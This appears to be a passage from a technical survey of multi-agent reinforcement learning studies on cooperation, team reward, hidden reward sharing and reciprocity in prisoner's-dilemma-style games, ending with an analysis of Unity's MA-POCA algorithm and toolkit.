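In test matches, two team-trained agents earned 68 points each, compared with 2 each for two selfish agents. But against a selfish agent, a team-trained agent earned 58 points less than another selfish agent would have. Its opponent also had no reason to cooperate, because playing selfishly against it earned 41 points more. The same pattern appeared in a modified version of the video game Pong, in which a player who scored gained 1 point and the other player lost 2.

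Neither kind of training produced reciprocity, so Lerer and Peysakhovich built it by hand from the two policies:

1. The agent begins with the policy it learned from the summed reward.
2. After each of its opponent's moves, it simulates the rest of the game to estimate how much the opponent gained by departing from the cooperative policy.
3. When these gains pass a set limit, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cost the opponent more than it gained.
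4. It then returns to the cooperative policy.

In the coin game, two of these agents earned 63 points each, almost as much as two unconditional cooperators. Against a selfish agent, each earned only 16 points less than it would have by playing selfishly, and an opponent facing one of these agents earned 33 points more by cooperating than by playing selfishly. It was important that the agents estimated the opponent's gain rather than checking whether it made the expected move. A version that switched permanently to the selfish policy after any unexpected move behaved almost exactly like a constant defector, because it treated harmless differences in play as defections.

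Lerer and Peysakhovich then fixed one player's policy and trained a new selfish learner against it. The learner learned to exploit the team-trained cooperator but to cooperate with the agent that could switch to defection. Training with team reward had produced the cooperative behaviour, and the researchers added the switching rule that made it conditional.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) found a similar weakness across a wider set of games. It trained groups of agents together, then tested them with unfamiliar partners. Each of three learning algorithms had a selfish version and a version rewarded with the group's average payoff. In two coordination games, the group-rewarded versions of two algorithms did about as well as the selfish versions in training, but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had met only cooperative partners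 during training, so defectors could exploit them.

Team-trained agents also scored lower overall, although the strangers they played with usually earned more. The main exception was Clean Up, a game where agents collect apples that grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Only the team-trained agents learned to play it significantly better than random.

### Teams within a larger population

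An agent that can recognise its teammates could cooperate with them and defect against everyone else. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, studied this possibility with 30 Q-learners that used neural networks. They divided the agents into equal teams, ranging from two teams of 15 to 15 teams of two, and compared these with a single team of 30 and with 30 individuals. An agent i in team Tᵢ received the average payoff of its team:

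TRᵢ = (1/|Tᵢ|) Σ Rⱼ, summed over all members j of Tᵢ.

In each episode, every agent played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with a randomly drawn opponent. The opponent was equally likely to come from any team, so with five teams the chance of meeting a teammate, ν, was 0.2. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised the opponent's by 2, 5 or 10. Training lasted a million episodes, and Radke and colleagues repeated each experiment five times.

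They also calculated when cooperation pays for an agent that doesn't know whether its opponent is a teammate. In their calculation, cooperating with a teammate adds (b − c)/2 to the pair's average payoff, while cooperating with an outsider costs c. Cooperation therefore pays when ν(b − c)/2 ≥ (1 − ν)c, which simplifies to

ν ≥ 2c/(b + c).

With c = 1, an agent has an incentive to defect unless its chance of meeting a teammate is at least 67 per cent when b = 2, 33 per cent when b = 5 and 18 per cent when b = 10. By this standard, the agents had an incentive to defect in 13 of the 18 combinations of team size and benefit.

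The condition is stricter than the team reward implies because it averages a teammate's gain over two players but counts the cost of helping an outsider in full. The reward formula divides both by the size of the team. Cooperating with a teammate adds b − c to the team's total, and cooperating with an outsider subtracts c. If ν is the chance of meeting a teammate, the average effect is νb − c, so cooperating is at least as good for the team as defecting when ν ≥ c/b. The same threshold applies to the degree of reciprocity under individual reward. With this correction, the agents had an incentive to defect in 9 of the 18 combinations, and the combination of five teams and b = 5 lies exactly on the boundary.

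But the trained agents could tell which team their opponent belonged to, so they could choose separately for teammates and outsiders. The policy that earned the most reward was always to cooperate with teammates and defect against everyone else.

With five teams of six and b = 2, the agents learned that policy. At b = 5 they learned to cooperate with outsiders as well, although defecting would have earned their team more. Radke and colleagues saw similar behaviour with every team size at b = 5 and b = 10, and these populations earned about as much as a single team of 30.

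None of the agents could reciprocate, although the paper calls their policies "reciprocally pro-social". An agent's only input was its opponent's team number. It didn't see which individual it was playing or what that individual had done, so it couldn't learn tit-for-tat toward individuals. At b = 2, whether agents cooperated depended on team membership, and at b = 5 they cooperated almost unconditionally.

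It is unclear why the agents cooperated with outsiders. A follow-up paper, *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023), suggests that team reward makes the payoff for each action less variable and that meetings with teammates strongly reinforce cooperation.

Another possibility is that team reward makes the cost of helping outsiders harder for an agent to detect. In a team of six, cooperating with an outsider lowers an agent's reward by only 1/6, or about 0.17. Each time anyone helps one of its teammates, its reward rises by b/6, which is 0.33 at b = 2 and 0.83 at b = 5. A larger benefit therefore makes the reward noisier without making defection more profitable. This would fit the difference between the results at b = 2 and b = 5, but neither paper tests it.

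### Mixing individual, team and group reward

In 2023, Radke and colleagues rewarded each agent with a weighted mix of its own payoff, its team's average and the whole population's average. They call the three weights, which add up to 1, the agent's credo. In the prisoner's dilemma, 25 agents in five teams played with b = 5 and a cost of 1, 2 or 3. The chance of meeting a teammate was 0.06, 0.2 or 0.5.

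Agents with only individual reward learned to defect. Those with only team reward learned to cooperate in five of the nine combinations of cost and matching. For an agent that couldn't recognise teammates, cooperation would be worthwhile in only one of the nine under the 2c/(b + c) condition, and in three under the c/b condition.

With a cost of 1, agents still cooperated often when they were somewhat selfish, giving a weight of 0.2 to their own payoff. They cooperated more when the rest of the weight was on the team than when it was on the whole population.

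A simple explanation for that difference is that a larger group dilutes the shared reward. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperating adds 4 to the population's total, and each of the 25 agents receives 0.16. When the shared reward has a weight of 0.8, this is worth about 0.13 to the agent, less than the 0.2 it loses through its individual reward. In a team of five, cooperating with a teammate brings each member 0.8, which is worth 0.64 at the same weight. The follow-up's incentive formula leaves out this effect because it treats the whole population as a pair.

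Since mutual cooperation gives the highest total in the prisoner's dilemma, full sharing is hard to improve on there. In Cleanup, a version of the apple-and-river game, agents also have to divide the work, and less sharing did better. Radke and colleagues trained six agents, in three teams of two, with these results:

| Weights (own, team, everyone) | Average reward per episode | Most common division of work |
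|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 230 | 4 clean, 2 pick apples |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 306 | 2 clean, 4 pick apples |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 250 | fewer than 2 full-time cleaners |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 299 | 2 clean, 4 pick apples |

When agents shared all their reward, too many of them cleaned. Cleaners received the same reward as apple pickers, and the agents settled into this division of work even though another would have earned them all more. When they received mostly team reward and a small individual reward, two more agents picked apples. Two of the teams then had one cleaner and one picker each, while both members of the third team picked apples and relied on the other teams' cleaning. Rewards still stayed fairly equal because each cleaner had a teammate who picked apples.

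Radke and colleagues suspect that full sharing makes credit assignment harder, because an agent's reward then depends on what all the other agents do. Algorithms for training teams, such as MA-POCA, address this problem.

Radke and Tilbury (2023) explain in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* how sharing reward weakens the learning signal. When an agent in a group of N earns a reward of r, it receives only r/N, and it also receives a share of its teammates' rewards at nearly every step. This makes it hard for the agent to tell useful actions from useless ones.

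Radke and Tilbury's solution was to let each agent adjust its own weights. Each agent used PPO to learn to play, while a separate Q-learner inside it changed its weights in steps of 0.2 after every 96 episodes, based on how much reward the agent had been earning. Six agents that began with full sharing ended with an average reward of 320, about 21 per cent more than the 264 earned by agents whose weights stayed fixed at full sharing. In one run they examined closely, an agent switched from cleaning to picking apples after a period of keeping more reward for itself and its team. Agents with fixed team reward still did better than the self-adjusting ones. There were only four runs of each kind.

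### How much sharing learners need in larger games

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the smallest amount of reward sharing that would make selfish learners cooperate. They first trained agents on individual reward, adding players one at a time, then raised the shared portion in steps and continued training. Each agent had its own neural network, and each experiment used five random seeds.

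In one game, Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as a patch empties and never return once it is bare. Selfish agents kept the patches alive in groups of up to four but stripped them in groups of five or more. When the seven agents kept 33 per cent of their own reward and divided the rest equally, the group collected 295 apples on average. When they kept 29 per cent, the average rose to 540, and sharing more did not improve it.

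In Clean Up, also with seven agents, the estimated limit was between 25 and 29 per cent. Before the agents shared reward, three of them cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left once apples appeared and returned only when apples stopped growing. After training with shared reward, one of the three cleaned full time and picked no apples.

Both limits are well above the 14 per cent that each of seven agents keeps under equal sharing. An agent that keeps 29 per cent gives each of the others about 12 per cent, so it values another agent's reward at 0.4 times its own. At 25 per cent, the ratio is 0.5. Reciprocity also stops being necessary at a ratio of 0.5 in the two-player running example, but this may be a coincidence, since the seven-agent games have no single b and c.

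Willis and colleagues checked the estimates with agents that had learned each game alone. The agents again failed to cooperate under individual reward, but they cooperated under both the estimated limit and equal sharing. The estimated limit gave the best results in both games, perhaps because agents that keep more of their own reward can see the effects of their actions more clearly. Agents could also learn to cooperate with slightly less sharing than the estimate, though more slowly, evidently because they started without selfish habits.

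Sharing did not help in a third game, where five agents chose between mushrooms that fed only the eater and mushrooms that fed others too. Rewards fell slightly as sharing increased. Eating a mushroom made more of the same kind grow, and in the long run even a selfish agent did better with a kind that fed everyone, so the game was not the social dilemma it had looked like. Agents trained from scratch on individual reward failed to learn this because the benefit arrived many steps later. They overcame this problem when Willis and colleagues introduced the other players gradually.

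## Random and hidden reward sharing

When the reward-sharing rule is fixed, agents usually learn to always defect if they keep most of their own reward, or to always cooperate if they share enough of it. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, varied the amount of sharing between episodes and gave each agent only imperfect information about it. The agents learned to cooperate and to retaliate against defectors, and they still did so in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where agents share no reward.

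### Drawing and hiding the weights

Each training episode begins with three steps:

1. Divide the agents into groups of random sizes, which can include groups of one. Agents share reward only within their group.
2. For each agent, draw a random number between 0 and 1 for its own payoff and another for each other group member's payoff. Divide these numbers by their sum, so that the agent's weights add up to 1.
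3. Give every agent a noisy copy of all the weights. The typical size of the error is itself random, between 0 and a maximum called σmax, with a separate draw for each agent and each weight. Agents see how uncertain their own copy is, but not how uncertain the others' copies are.

The weights form a matrix T. If Rⱼ is agent j's payoff in the game, agent i's training reward is

Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ Rⱼ.

For example, in an episode with two agents, one might weight its own payoff by 0.7 and the other's by 0.3, but see the 0.3 as 0.6. Two agents can only be grouped together or apart, so half of their episodes are purely selfish.

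Baker trained recurrent neural networks with PPO. The networks that chose the moves received only the noisy reward-sharing weights, while separate networks that estimated future reward during training received the true ones. Each agent had a 10 per cent chance of playing as an earlier version of itself.

### Why the partner's move becomes evidence

As in the previous section, s is the weight an agent puts on its partner's payoff. With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperating with a partner that never responds increases an agent's reward when s is above 1/3. An agent that knows s can apply this rule without watching its partner, but otherwise it has to estimate s. Its partner's behaviour helps it do so because reward sharing within a group is mutual.

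Suppose an agent has no information about its weight, while its partner knows its own weight exactly and cooperates only when that weight is above 1/3. If the two are in the same group, the partner cooperates three-quarters of the time. If they aren't, it never does. One act of cooperation is worth 3s − 1 to the agent, so its best move depends on the average s given what it has seen:

| What the agent has seen | Chance that the two share reward | Average s | Value of cooperating |
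|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Partner cooperated | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Partner defected | 1/5 | 0.1 | −0.7 |

The table treats the weights of two agents in the same group as independent. The agent should cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, as tit-for-tat does. Other payoffs change the numbers, but the signs in the last two rows stay the same whenever b is greater than c.

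Once some agents respond in this way, a partner that knows it is selfish can also gain by cooperating, because it faces strong reciprocity. If every selfish partner did so, cooperation would no longer be evidence that two agents share reward, and the agent's estimate of s would fall back to 0.25. But at that weight the reciprocity threshold is only 0.2 instead of 0.5, so even a mildly reciprocal partner makes cooperation worthwhile. The calculation shows why an agent's doubt about its own reward can favour conditional play, though it doesn't establish where learning will end up.

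Baker cites a related result from economics. In 1982, Kreps and colleagues showed that players who are unsure of each other's strategy or payoffs often cooperate even in a match of fixed length.

Varied preferences are not enough without this uncertainty. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained four agents that valued others' rewards to different, fixed degrees, from slightly competitive to strongly altruistic. They then trained a selfish newcomer against these four. In a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, the newcomer learned to defect against everyone, because its partners had learned only unconditional strategies. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, a newcomer trained the same way tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

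Uncertainty about whether interests align also does little to help cooperation if agents can't learn from each other's behaviour. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024), agents met infrequently and had noisy information about how far their interests coincided. This uncertainty substantially reduced cooperation, even in games where cooperating was the best move for each agent. Cooperation recovered when agents could see each other's reputations and an effective social norm determined them.

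### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Baker's payoffs were twice those of the running example, so the thresholds are the same. Training matches had a 0.1 probability of ending after each round. The agents saw both players' last moves and the round number, but not when the match would end. In the tests, every match lasted ten rounds, and each agent had a weight of 1 on its own payoff, with no uncertainty about that weight. Baker compared these agents with a selfish baseline trained on its own payoff throughout, and averaged the results over ten runs.

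The first measure was how often an agent defected in a match against itself. The selfish agents ended up always defecting, while the agents with random, hidden weights came to cooperate, and did so sooner when σmax was higher.

Baker also tested whether this cooperation was conditional by playing the agents against always-defect and always-cooperate. The score was the number of times the agents defected against always-defect minus the number of times they defected against always-cooperate. An unconditional strategy scores 0 and tit-for-tat scores 9. The trained agents punished always-defect, and uncertainty during training made this behaviour more stable.

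The test gives a rough measure of reciprocity, but it can't identify tit-for-tat, because grim trigger also scores 9. A reactive player's expected score is nine times its degree of reciprocity, since only its opening move is the same against both opponents. With a 0.9 chance of another round, a selfish opponent does better by cooperating only if the player's reciprocity exceeds about 0.56, which corresponds to a score above 5.

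Another experiment varied how evenly group members shared reward, from the random weights described above to "hard" teams, whose members shared almost equally. With hard teams and no uncertainty, reciprocity never emerged. An agent in that setting observes whether its weight on its partner is 0 or about 1/2, so it only needs to always defect in the first case and always cooperate in the second. Softer sharing and more uncertainty both made reciprocity appear sooner. Baker set a low standard for reciprocity, though, counting a policy as reciprocal if it defected just once more against always-defect than against always-cooperate. A reactive player can meet that standard with a degree of reciprocity of only 0.11.

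### When both agents have the same information

Adding noise could have helped in some simpler way, for instance by making the agents explore more. Baker tested this by keeping σmax at 0.5 and changing who knew what:

| Noise during training | Result in the selfish game |
|---|---|
| Separate errors and separate levels of uncertainty | Cooperation, with strong retaliation |
| Separate errors, same level of uncertainty | Cooperation, with weaker retaliation |
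| Same errors, same level of uncertainty | Always-defect |

When both agents saw the same noisy weights, neither could learn anything about its reward from watching the other. They returned to mutual defection, although their information was just as noisy as before. Similarly, agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* defected once they no longer had to work out whom they were facing.

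When agents have separate errors but equal uncertainty, each can still learn something from its partner's moves. These agents cooperated with each other, but they often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected.

The agents also needed some variety in their opponents. Playing against earlier versions greatly stabilised reciprocity in the two-player game.

### Reputation and teams

Baker next had three agents take turns playing in pairs while the third watched. In one test, the trained agent watched until the last round, then played against a stranger that had always cooperated or always defected. It usually copied the stranger's behavior. Neither the selfish baseline nor agents trained with random reward-sharing weights but no uncertainty about them learned to do this.

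In a harder test, the trained agent played a few rounds with a cooperative partner. That partner then played against an agent that always defected, and finally the trained agent played against both. It favoured its earlier partner by up to 60 percentage points in some runs, but only after training with uncertainty and frequent play against earlier versions of itself. Because the two had already met, direct reciprocity could explain part of this preference.

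These agents had to remember reputations by themselves. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) builds in more of the mechanism. It uses fixed rules to judge each agent's behaviour, and the resulting reputation affects that agent's reward.

To study team formation, Baker designed a five-player game called Prisoner's Buddy. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish agents formed no pairs and earned nothing, while agents trained with random reward-sharing weights paired up and mostly stayed together for the whole episode.

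The results were weaker in Oasis, a simulated physical world with three agents and enough food for two. At σmax = 1, a single agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had formed a coalition. But agents trained in fixed teams, with two agents on one team and one on the other, controlled the food more consistently and earned more. In the apple-growing games Harvest and Cleanup, random sharing raised the group's reward whether or not the agents were uncertain about the sharing, so those results provide little evidence about reciprocity.

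### Unselfish training and selfish tests

These agents trained on rewards other than their own, so their success doesn't show that two independent learners, each maximising only its own payoff, would discover reciprocity.

Baker answers with the selfish test, in which the agents cooperated although they had no stake in each other's payoffs. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, asked why the agents didn't defect, since training should have taught them that other selfish agents do. Baker replied that in some training episodes both agents are selfish but only one has this information. That agent still faces a partner that may respond to cooperation, so cooperating can raise its payoff.

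This explanation fits the threshold calculation but is probably incomplete. Agents trained with equal levels of uncertainty also cooperated in the selfish test, even though such an agent, when certain of its own weights, can infer that its partner is certain too. These agents may partly be carrying over habits from episodes with slightly more uncertainty. Baker also reports anecdotally that agents generally did better in tests when they were given accurate, selfish weights but told that the weights were highly uncertain.

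A stronger test would be to continue training the agents on individual reward alone and see whether they keep cooperating. Baker reports no such test. Earlier examples suggest that the agents would get little or no learning signal about retaliation while both cooperated, so they could gradually stop retaliating against defection and become open to exploitation.

The reviewers were divided. The NeurIPS meta-review called the results compelling but objected that the method lacked theoretical justification and its robustness was unclear. Another criticism was that the prisoner's dilemma experiments used only one set of payoffs. The calculation above suggests that the basic incentive doesn't depend on those payoffs, but it covers only an uninformed agent facing a fully informed partner.

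### Later work

The prisoner's dilemma experiment appears to have no published replication, though later researchers have developed related methods. In *Role Play* (Long, Wen and colleagues, 2024), each agent receives a random role that sets how it values its own reward and the average reward of the others. A single network learns to play every role, and a second network predicts the other agents' roles from what the agent has observed. In Harvest, CleanUp and the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, agents trained this way did better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with the comparison methods. Each agent always knows its own role, so a partner's behaviour is evidence about the partner and not about the agent's own reward.

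Baker's method is also hard to use outside a simulation because it needs access to other agents' payoffs. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) raises this objection to reward-sharing methods in general, pointing out that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to each other. In the paper's alternative, each agent learns to predict its own reward and applies that prediction to what it sees happen to others.

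Mohamed and colleagues tested this in three games. In Clean Up and in Escape Room, where some agents must take a penalty to pull a lever so that others can leave, the best version did as well as agents that could see everyone's true rewards. In Commons Harvest, the agents with true rewards collected more in total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent. The method still requires the other agents' observations and actions during training, and its estimates match their actual rewards only if all agents value the same outcomes equally.

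## How MA-POCA trains a team, and what it does in the prisoner's dilemma

MA-POCA (multi-agent posthumous credit assignment) is an algorithm from the game-engine company Unity Technologies for training teams of agents. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for teams whose members can die or join partway through a game. Two teammates trained with it on the prisoner's dilemma should come to cooperate, because they would share their reward, but nothing in the algorithm would lead them to cooperate conditionally.

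### A critic for the whole team

To estimate how much each agent's move contributed to the shared reward, MA-POCA uses extra networks that run only during training:

1. After each step, every member of the team receives the same reward.
2. Each agent chooses its moves with a policy network whose only input is what that agent observes.
3. A central critic takes the observations of all the agents still in the game and estimates the team's future reward.
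4. A baseline network makes a separate estimate for each agent. For agent j, its input is j's observation and the observations and moves of j's teammates, but not j's own move.
5. The advantage of j's move is the team's result minus this baseline. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits the size of each change as PPO does.

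The "result" in the last step combines the rewards the team received over the following time steps with the critic's estimates of the reward still to come.

The baseline separates agent j's contribution from everyone else's. The network never receives j's move, so it can at best predict the average result over the moves j tends to make in that situation. Subtracting this average from the actual result gives the effect of j's choice, with the teammates' current moves held fixed. Cohen and colleagues took this idea from COMA, an older algorithm, but MA-POCA doesn't require the fixed number of agents or limited set of possible moves that COMA's original design did.

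Cohen and colleagues found that separate networks for the critic and the baseline worked better than a shared one. The trainer Unity released for general use computes both with one network, so its results may differ somewhat from the paper's.

### Credit for agents that have left

The word "posthumous" refers to moves that help the team but remove the agent from the game. In Dungeon Escape, one of the test games, a team of five earns 1 point if at least one member gets out through a locked door. A dragon holds the key, and an agent can kill it only by running into it, which removes both of them before the team escapes.

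PPO counts rewards only up to an agent's own removal, so running into the dragon gives a return of 0. Suppose the expected return from that position is 0.4. The sacrifice then has an advantage of −0.4, and the agent learns to avoid it. MA-POCA also counts the critic's value estimate for the remaining agents. If they now have a 0.8 chance of escaping and γ is 0.99, the sacrifice has a return of about 0.79. Against the same 0.4 baseline, its advantage is +0.39.

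Earlier algorithms handled missing agents with absorbing states, which are dummy observations that fill an agent's place until the episode ends. The critic must then have room for the largest possible team and learn to ignore the dummies. MA-POCA instead uses attention, a type of network layer that accepts a varying number of inputs, so its critic processes only the agents that are present.

Cohen and colleagues compared the two approaches by training networks to compute the mean of up to ten numbers, a simple task outside reinforcement learning. An ordinary network, with dummy values filling the unused inputs, learned more slowly when more inputs could be unused. The attention network learned faster and handled the varying number of inputs better.

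### Tests against COMA and PPO

The main experiments compared MA-POCA with COMA and PPO on four tasks, with ten runs of each algorithm per task:

| Task | What the team has to do | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Push Block | Three agents push five blocks to a goal, and the largest blocks need all three | 1 to 3 per block, minus a small time penalty |
| Simple Spread | Three agents cover three targets without colliding | Higher when agents are closer to the targets, with a penalty for collisions |
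| Baton Pass | Each agent collects an orb, then presses a button that creates the next orb and the next agent | 1 per orb, up to 20, minus a small time penalty |
| Dungeon Escape | One agent sacrifices itself for the key and a teammate escapes | 1 for escaping |

In the first two tasks, where the team stays the same, MA-POCA learned slightly faster than COMA. In the other two, MA-POCA learned much faster and varied less between runs, although COMA eventually found the best policy too. PPO settled on a worse policy in all four tasks. In Dungeon Escape, PPO succeeded about half the time, when an agent happened to run into the dragon, and its reward fell during training as agents learned to avoid the dragon.

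Unity built three of the four tasks itself, including the two where agents leave or join, because few existing tasks had this feature. The tests support the narrower conclusion that MA-POCA is good at assigning credit when a team's size changes. They don't show how it handles a conflict of interest, because every task rewards the team as a whole and no agent can gain at a teammate's expense.

### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

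A single round with b = 2 and c = 1 separates the effect of sharing reward from the effect of the algorithm. Suppose both agents cooperate half the time. The baseline is then the average of what the agent would get by cooperating and by defecting, given its teammate's move:

| Reward | Teammate's move | Agent cooperates | Agent defects | Baseline | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
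| Sum of both payoffs | Cooperate | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Sum of both payoffs | Defect | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Own payoff only | Cooperate | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Own payoff only | Defect | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Cooperating has an advantage of +0.5 with summed payoffs, whatever the teammate does. The same algorithm gives an advantage of −0.5 with individual payoffs, so the sign changes only because the reward is shared.

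MA-POCA makes this signal less noisy. An ordinary baseline for the summed reward would be its overall average, which is 1. Against that baseline, cooperating has an advantage of +1 when the teammate cooperates and 0 when it defects. The average advantage is still +0.5, so PPO would also learn to cooperate from the summed reward, but its signal would depend partly on which action the teammate happened to take.

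This matters more in large teams. Suppose ten teammates can each give up 1 point to give another member 2, and each does so half the time. An agent's own choice moves the team's total 0.5 above or below its average, while the other nine agents' choices typically move it by about 1.5. An accurate counterfactual baseline removes all the variation caused by the other nine.

In the repeated game, cooperating starts with an advantage of +0.5 whether the teammate last cooperated or defected. MA-POCA therefore raises both p and q, like the gradient learners with equally shared reward described earlier.

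### Karts at a crossing

*Cooperation Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (Vaigarai, Shaik and Nidamanuri, 2023) applies MA-POCA to a repeated dilemma in which two karts drive around a track and meet at a crossing that only one can pass at a time. A kart cooperates by waiting and defects by moving.

R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. The repeated prisoner's dilemma normally requires 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation pays more than taking turns. In the running example, 2R is 2 and T + S is 1. Vaigarai and colleagues reversed this condition to encourage turn-taking. They don't report their payoffs, but T = 5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0 would fit. With these values, two karts that always wait would each earn 2 per round, while two that take turns would each average 2.5.

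The goal of the experiment was therefore turn-taking rather than tit-for-tat, although the two can look the same. Under the proposed rule, each kart changes its move every round. Once one kart has gone ahead and the other has waited, they alternate just as two tit-for-tat players do after only one of them defects. The two rules differ only after both karts have made the same move. If both have just waited, a tit-for-tat player waits again, while a kart that always changes its move goes ahead.

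Vaigarai and colleagues also calculated how much players must value the future for turn-taking to last. They compared a player that keeps alternating with one that defects twice in a row and thereby sets off permanent mutual defection. If δ is the discount factor, alternating is better when

(T + δS)/(1 − δ²) > T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ², subtracting T and dividing by δ gives S + δT > P + δP, and therefore

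δ > (P − S)/(T − P).

The paper prints T − R instead of T − P, which makes the condition too strict. With the payoffs above, the threshold should be 1/4, not the printed 1/3. At δ = 0.3, a player whose turn it is to wait would earn about 1.65 by continuing to alternate and 1.43 by defecting from then on, so alternating is better even though the printed condition does not hold.

This condition assumes that each player keeps its own payoff. If the karts share their payoffs, the total is 5 when one waits and the other moves, 4 when both wait and 2 when both move. Each kart then does best by doing the opposite of its teammate, however little it values the future. But the total is 5 whichever kart waits, so taking turns earns the team no more than always letting the same kart go first.

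Vaigarai and colleagues noticed this kind of fixed role when they trained a three-agent version of Dungeon Escape, where one agent tended to become the regular sacrifice. They then had each agent remember its last two episodes. An agent that had sacrificed itself in either episode would not do so in the next one, while an agent that had escaped both times would try to sacrifice itself. The agents took turns and completed the task about as successfully as before. This rule isn't reciprocity, because it depends on an agent's own past and not on how its teammates treated it. The researchers also seem to have supplied the rule, so the agents did not have to discover it.

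It is also unclear how much the karts learned. Vaigarai and colleagues say each kart needs to know its previous choice and "shift accordingly", which could mean a learned policy or a programmed rule. They show one kart waiting and then the other, but report no learning curves, success rates or comparison with another algorithm. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that MA-POCA agents learn to take turns, and no evidence that they learn tit-for-tat. No later study appears to have trained agents with MA-POCA in a repeated dilemma and tested whether they retaliate.

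### How Unity's toolkit adds up rewards

Anyone who runs the prisoner's dilemma in Unity's toolkit can accidentally make the agents share rewards, because the toolkit has both group and individual rewards. Unity explains that every member of a group receives the same group reward, whether or not its own action led to it. An individual reward goes only to the agent that earned it, according to *Agents*, a page of the toolkit's manual.

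But in Unity's *POCA trainer*, the code that added MA-POCA to the toolkit, each agent learns from the sum of its own reward, its groupmates' individual rewards and the group reward. Unity's programmers explain in a comment that agents should learn to help each other earn individual rewards. PPO in the same toolkit leaves out the groupmates' individual rewards.

The same two-player game can therefore give agents opposite incentives, depending on the setup:

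| Algorithm and setup | What each agent learns from | Average advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, individual payoffs | Own payoff | −0.5 |
| PPO, total payoff as a group reward | Sum of payoffs | +0.5 |
| MA-POCA, individual payoffs, players in one group | Sum of payoffs | +0.5 |
| MA-POCA, individual payoffs, players in separate groups | Own payoff | −0.5 |

If an experimenter puts both players in one group, gives each its own payoff and switches from PPO to MA-POCA, the players will probably start cooperating instead of defecting. The switch also changes the reward, so this result would not show that MA-POCA's better credit assignment caused the cooperation.

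Summing rewards suits the games MA-POCA was built for. Berges (2021), in *ML-Agents plays DodgeBall*, describes a game where an agent earns 0.1 for hitting an opponent, while its team earns 1 for winning, plus a bonus for winning quickly, and loses 1 for a defeat. Since teammates also learn from each other's hits, they have no reason to compete for them. Over about 160 million training steps, the agents progressed from shooting at random to charging into enemy territory as a group. In a capture-the-flag version, some learned to guard their own base while others went after the enemy flag.

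Without this pooling, a mix of individual and collective reward can be much harder to learn from. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), agents share a single key. Each earns a reward for opening its own door, and the group earns a larger one if every door opens. To earn the group reward, agents have to drop the key for others after using it, but an agent can't see that another agent dropped the key for it. Several leading algorithms, including some designed for teams, failed at this simple task.

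### Self-play between teams

In the toolkit, agents that work together belong to the same group, and opposing sides have different team numbers. Unity's two-a-side soccer example has both groups and team numbers, and it uses MA-POCA within each side and self-play between them.

In self-play, one side learns while the other uses a fixed copy of a policy. Under the defaults in Unity's *Training Configuration File*, the learner faces the latest policy half the time and one of the last ten stored copies the other half. The toolkit stores a copy every 20,000 steps, so the pool goes back only about 200,000 steps. In the soccer example, the pool goes back about 500,000 steps in a run of up to 100 million.

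A pool like this keeps an agent from adapting only to its current opponent, but recent copies of one policy are usually similar. If the policy is already moving toward defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the pool may contain no strong reciprocators. Piche and colleagues trained language models against stored copies of themselves, and the models still learned to defect.

The toolkit's Elo rating, which measures playing strength from wins and losses, also depends on matches having winners. It counts a positive final reward as a win, zero as a draw and a negative reward as a loss. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the final reward would normally be the payoff from the last round. Two players that cooperated in that round would both count as winners, even if one had exploited the other in every earlier round. The rating would therefore be a poor measure of how well either had played. An experimenter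 could instead give a final reward for outscoring the opponent, but that would introduce rivalry and change the incentive to cooperate.

### What a fair test for tit-for-tat would need

A fair test would give MA-POCA and PPO the same rewards, once with individual payoffs and once with summed payoffs. For individual payoffs, each MA-POCA player needs its own group. The baseline then has no teammates' moves to account for, so MA-POCA should behave much like PPO.

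Several other details of the setup matter:

- **Memory.** The agents need to observe both players' last moves. Unity's toolkit can add earlier observations to the current one, but it fills the missing entries with zeros at the start of a match. If zero also stands for defection, an agent can't tell the opening round from a round after mutual defection, and so can't learn to open with cooperation and still retaliate. Separate inputs for "cooperated" and "defected" avoid this problem.
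- **Timing.** Both players have to choose at the same step. MA-POCA also works when teammates act at different times, so the algorithm itself won't reveal a mistake here.
- **Partners.** The same two agents must play each other for many rounds, with an uncertain ending, unlike the agents that Radke and colleagues paired afresh for every round.
- **Opponents after training.** The agents should face a constant defector and a constant cooperator, as well as a cooperator that defects once.

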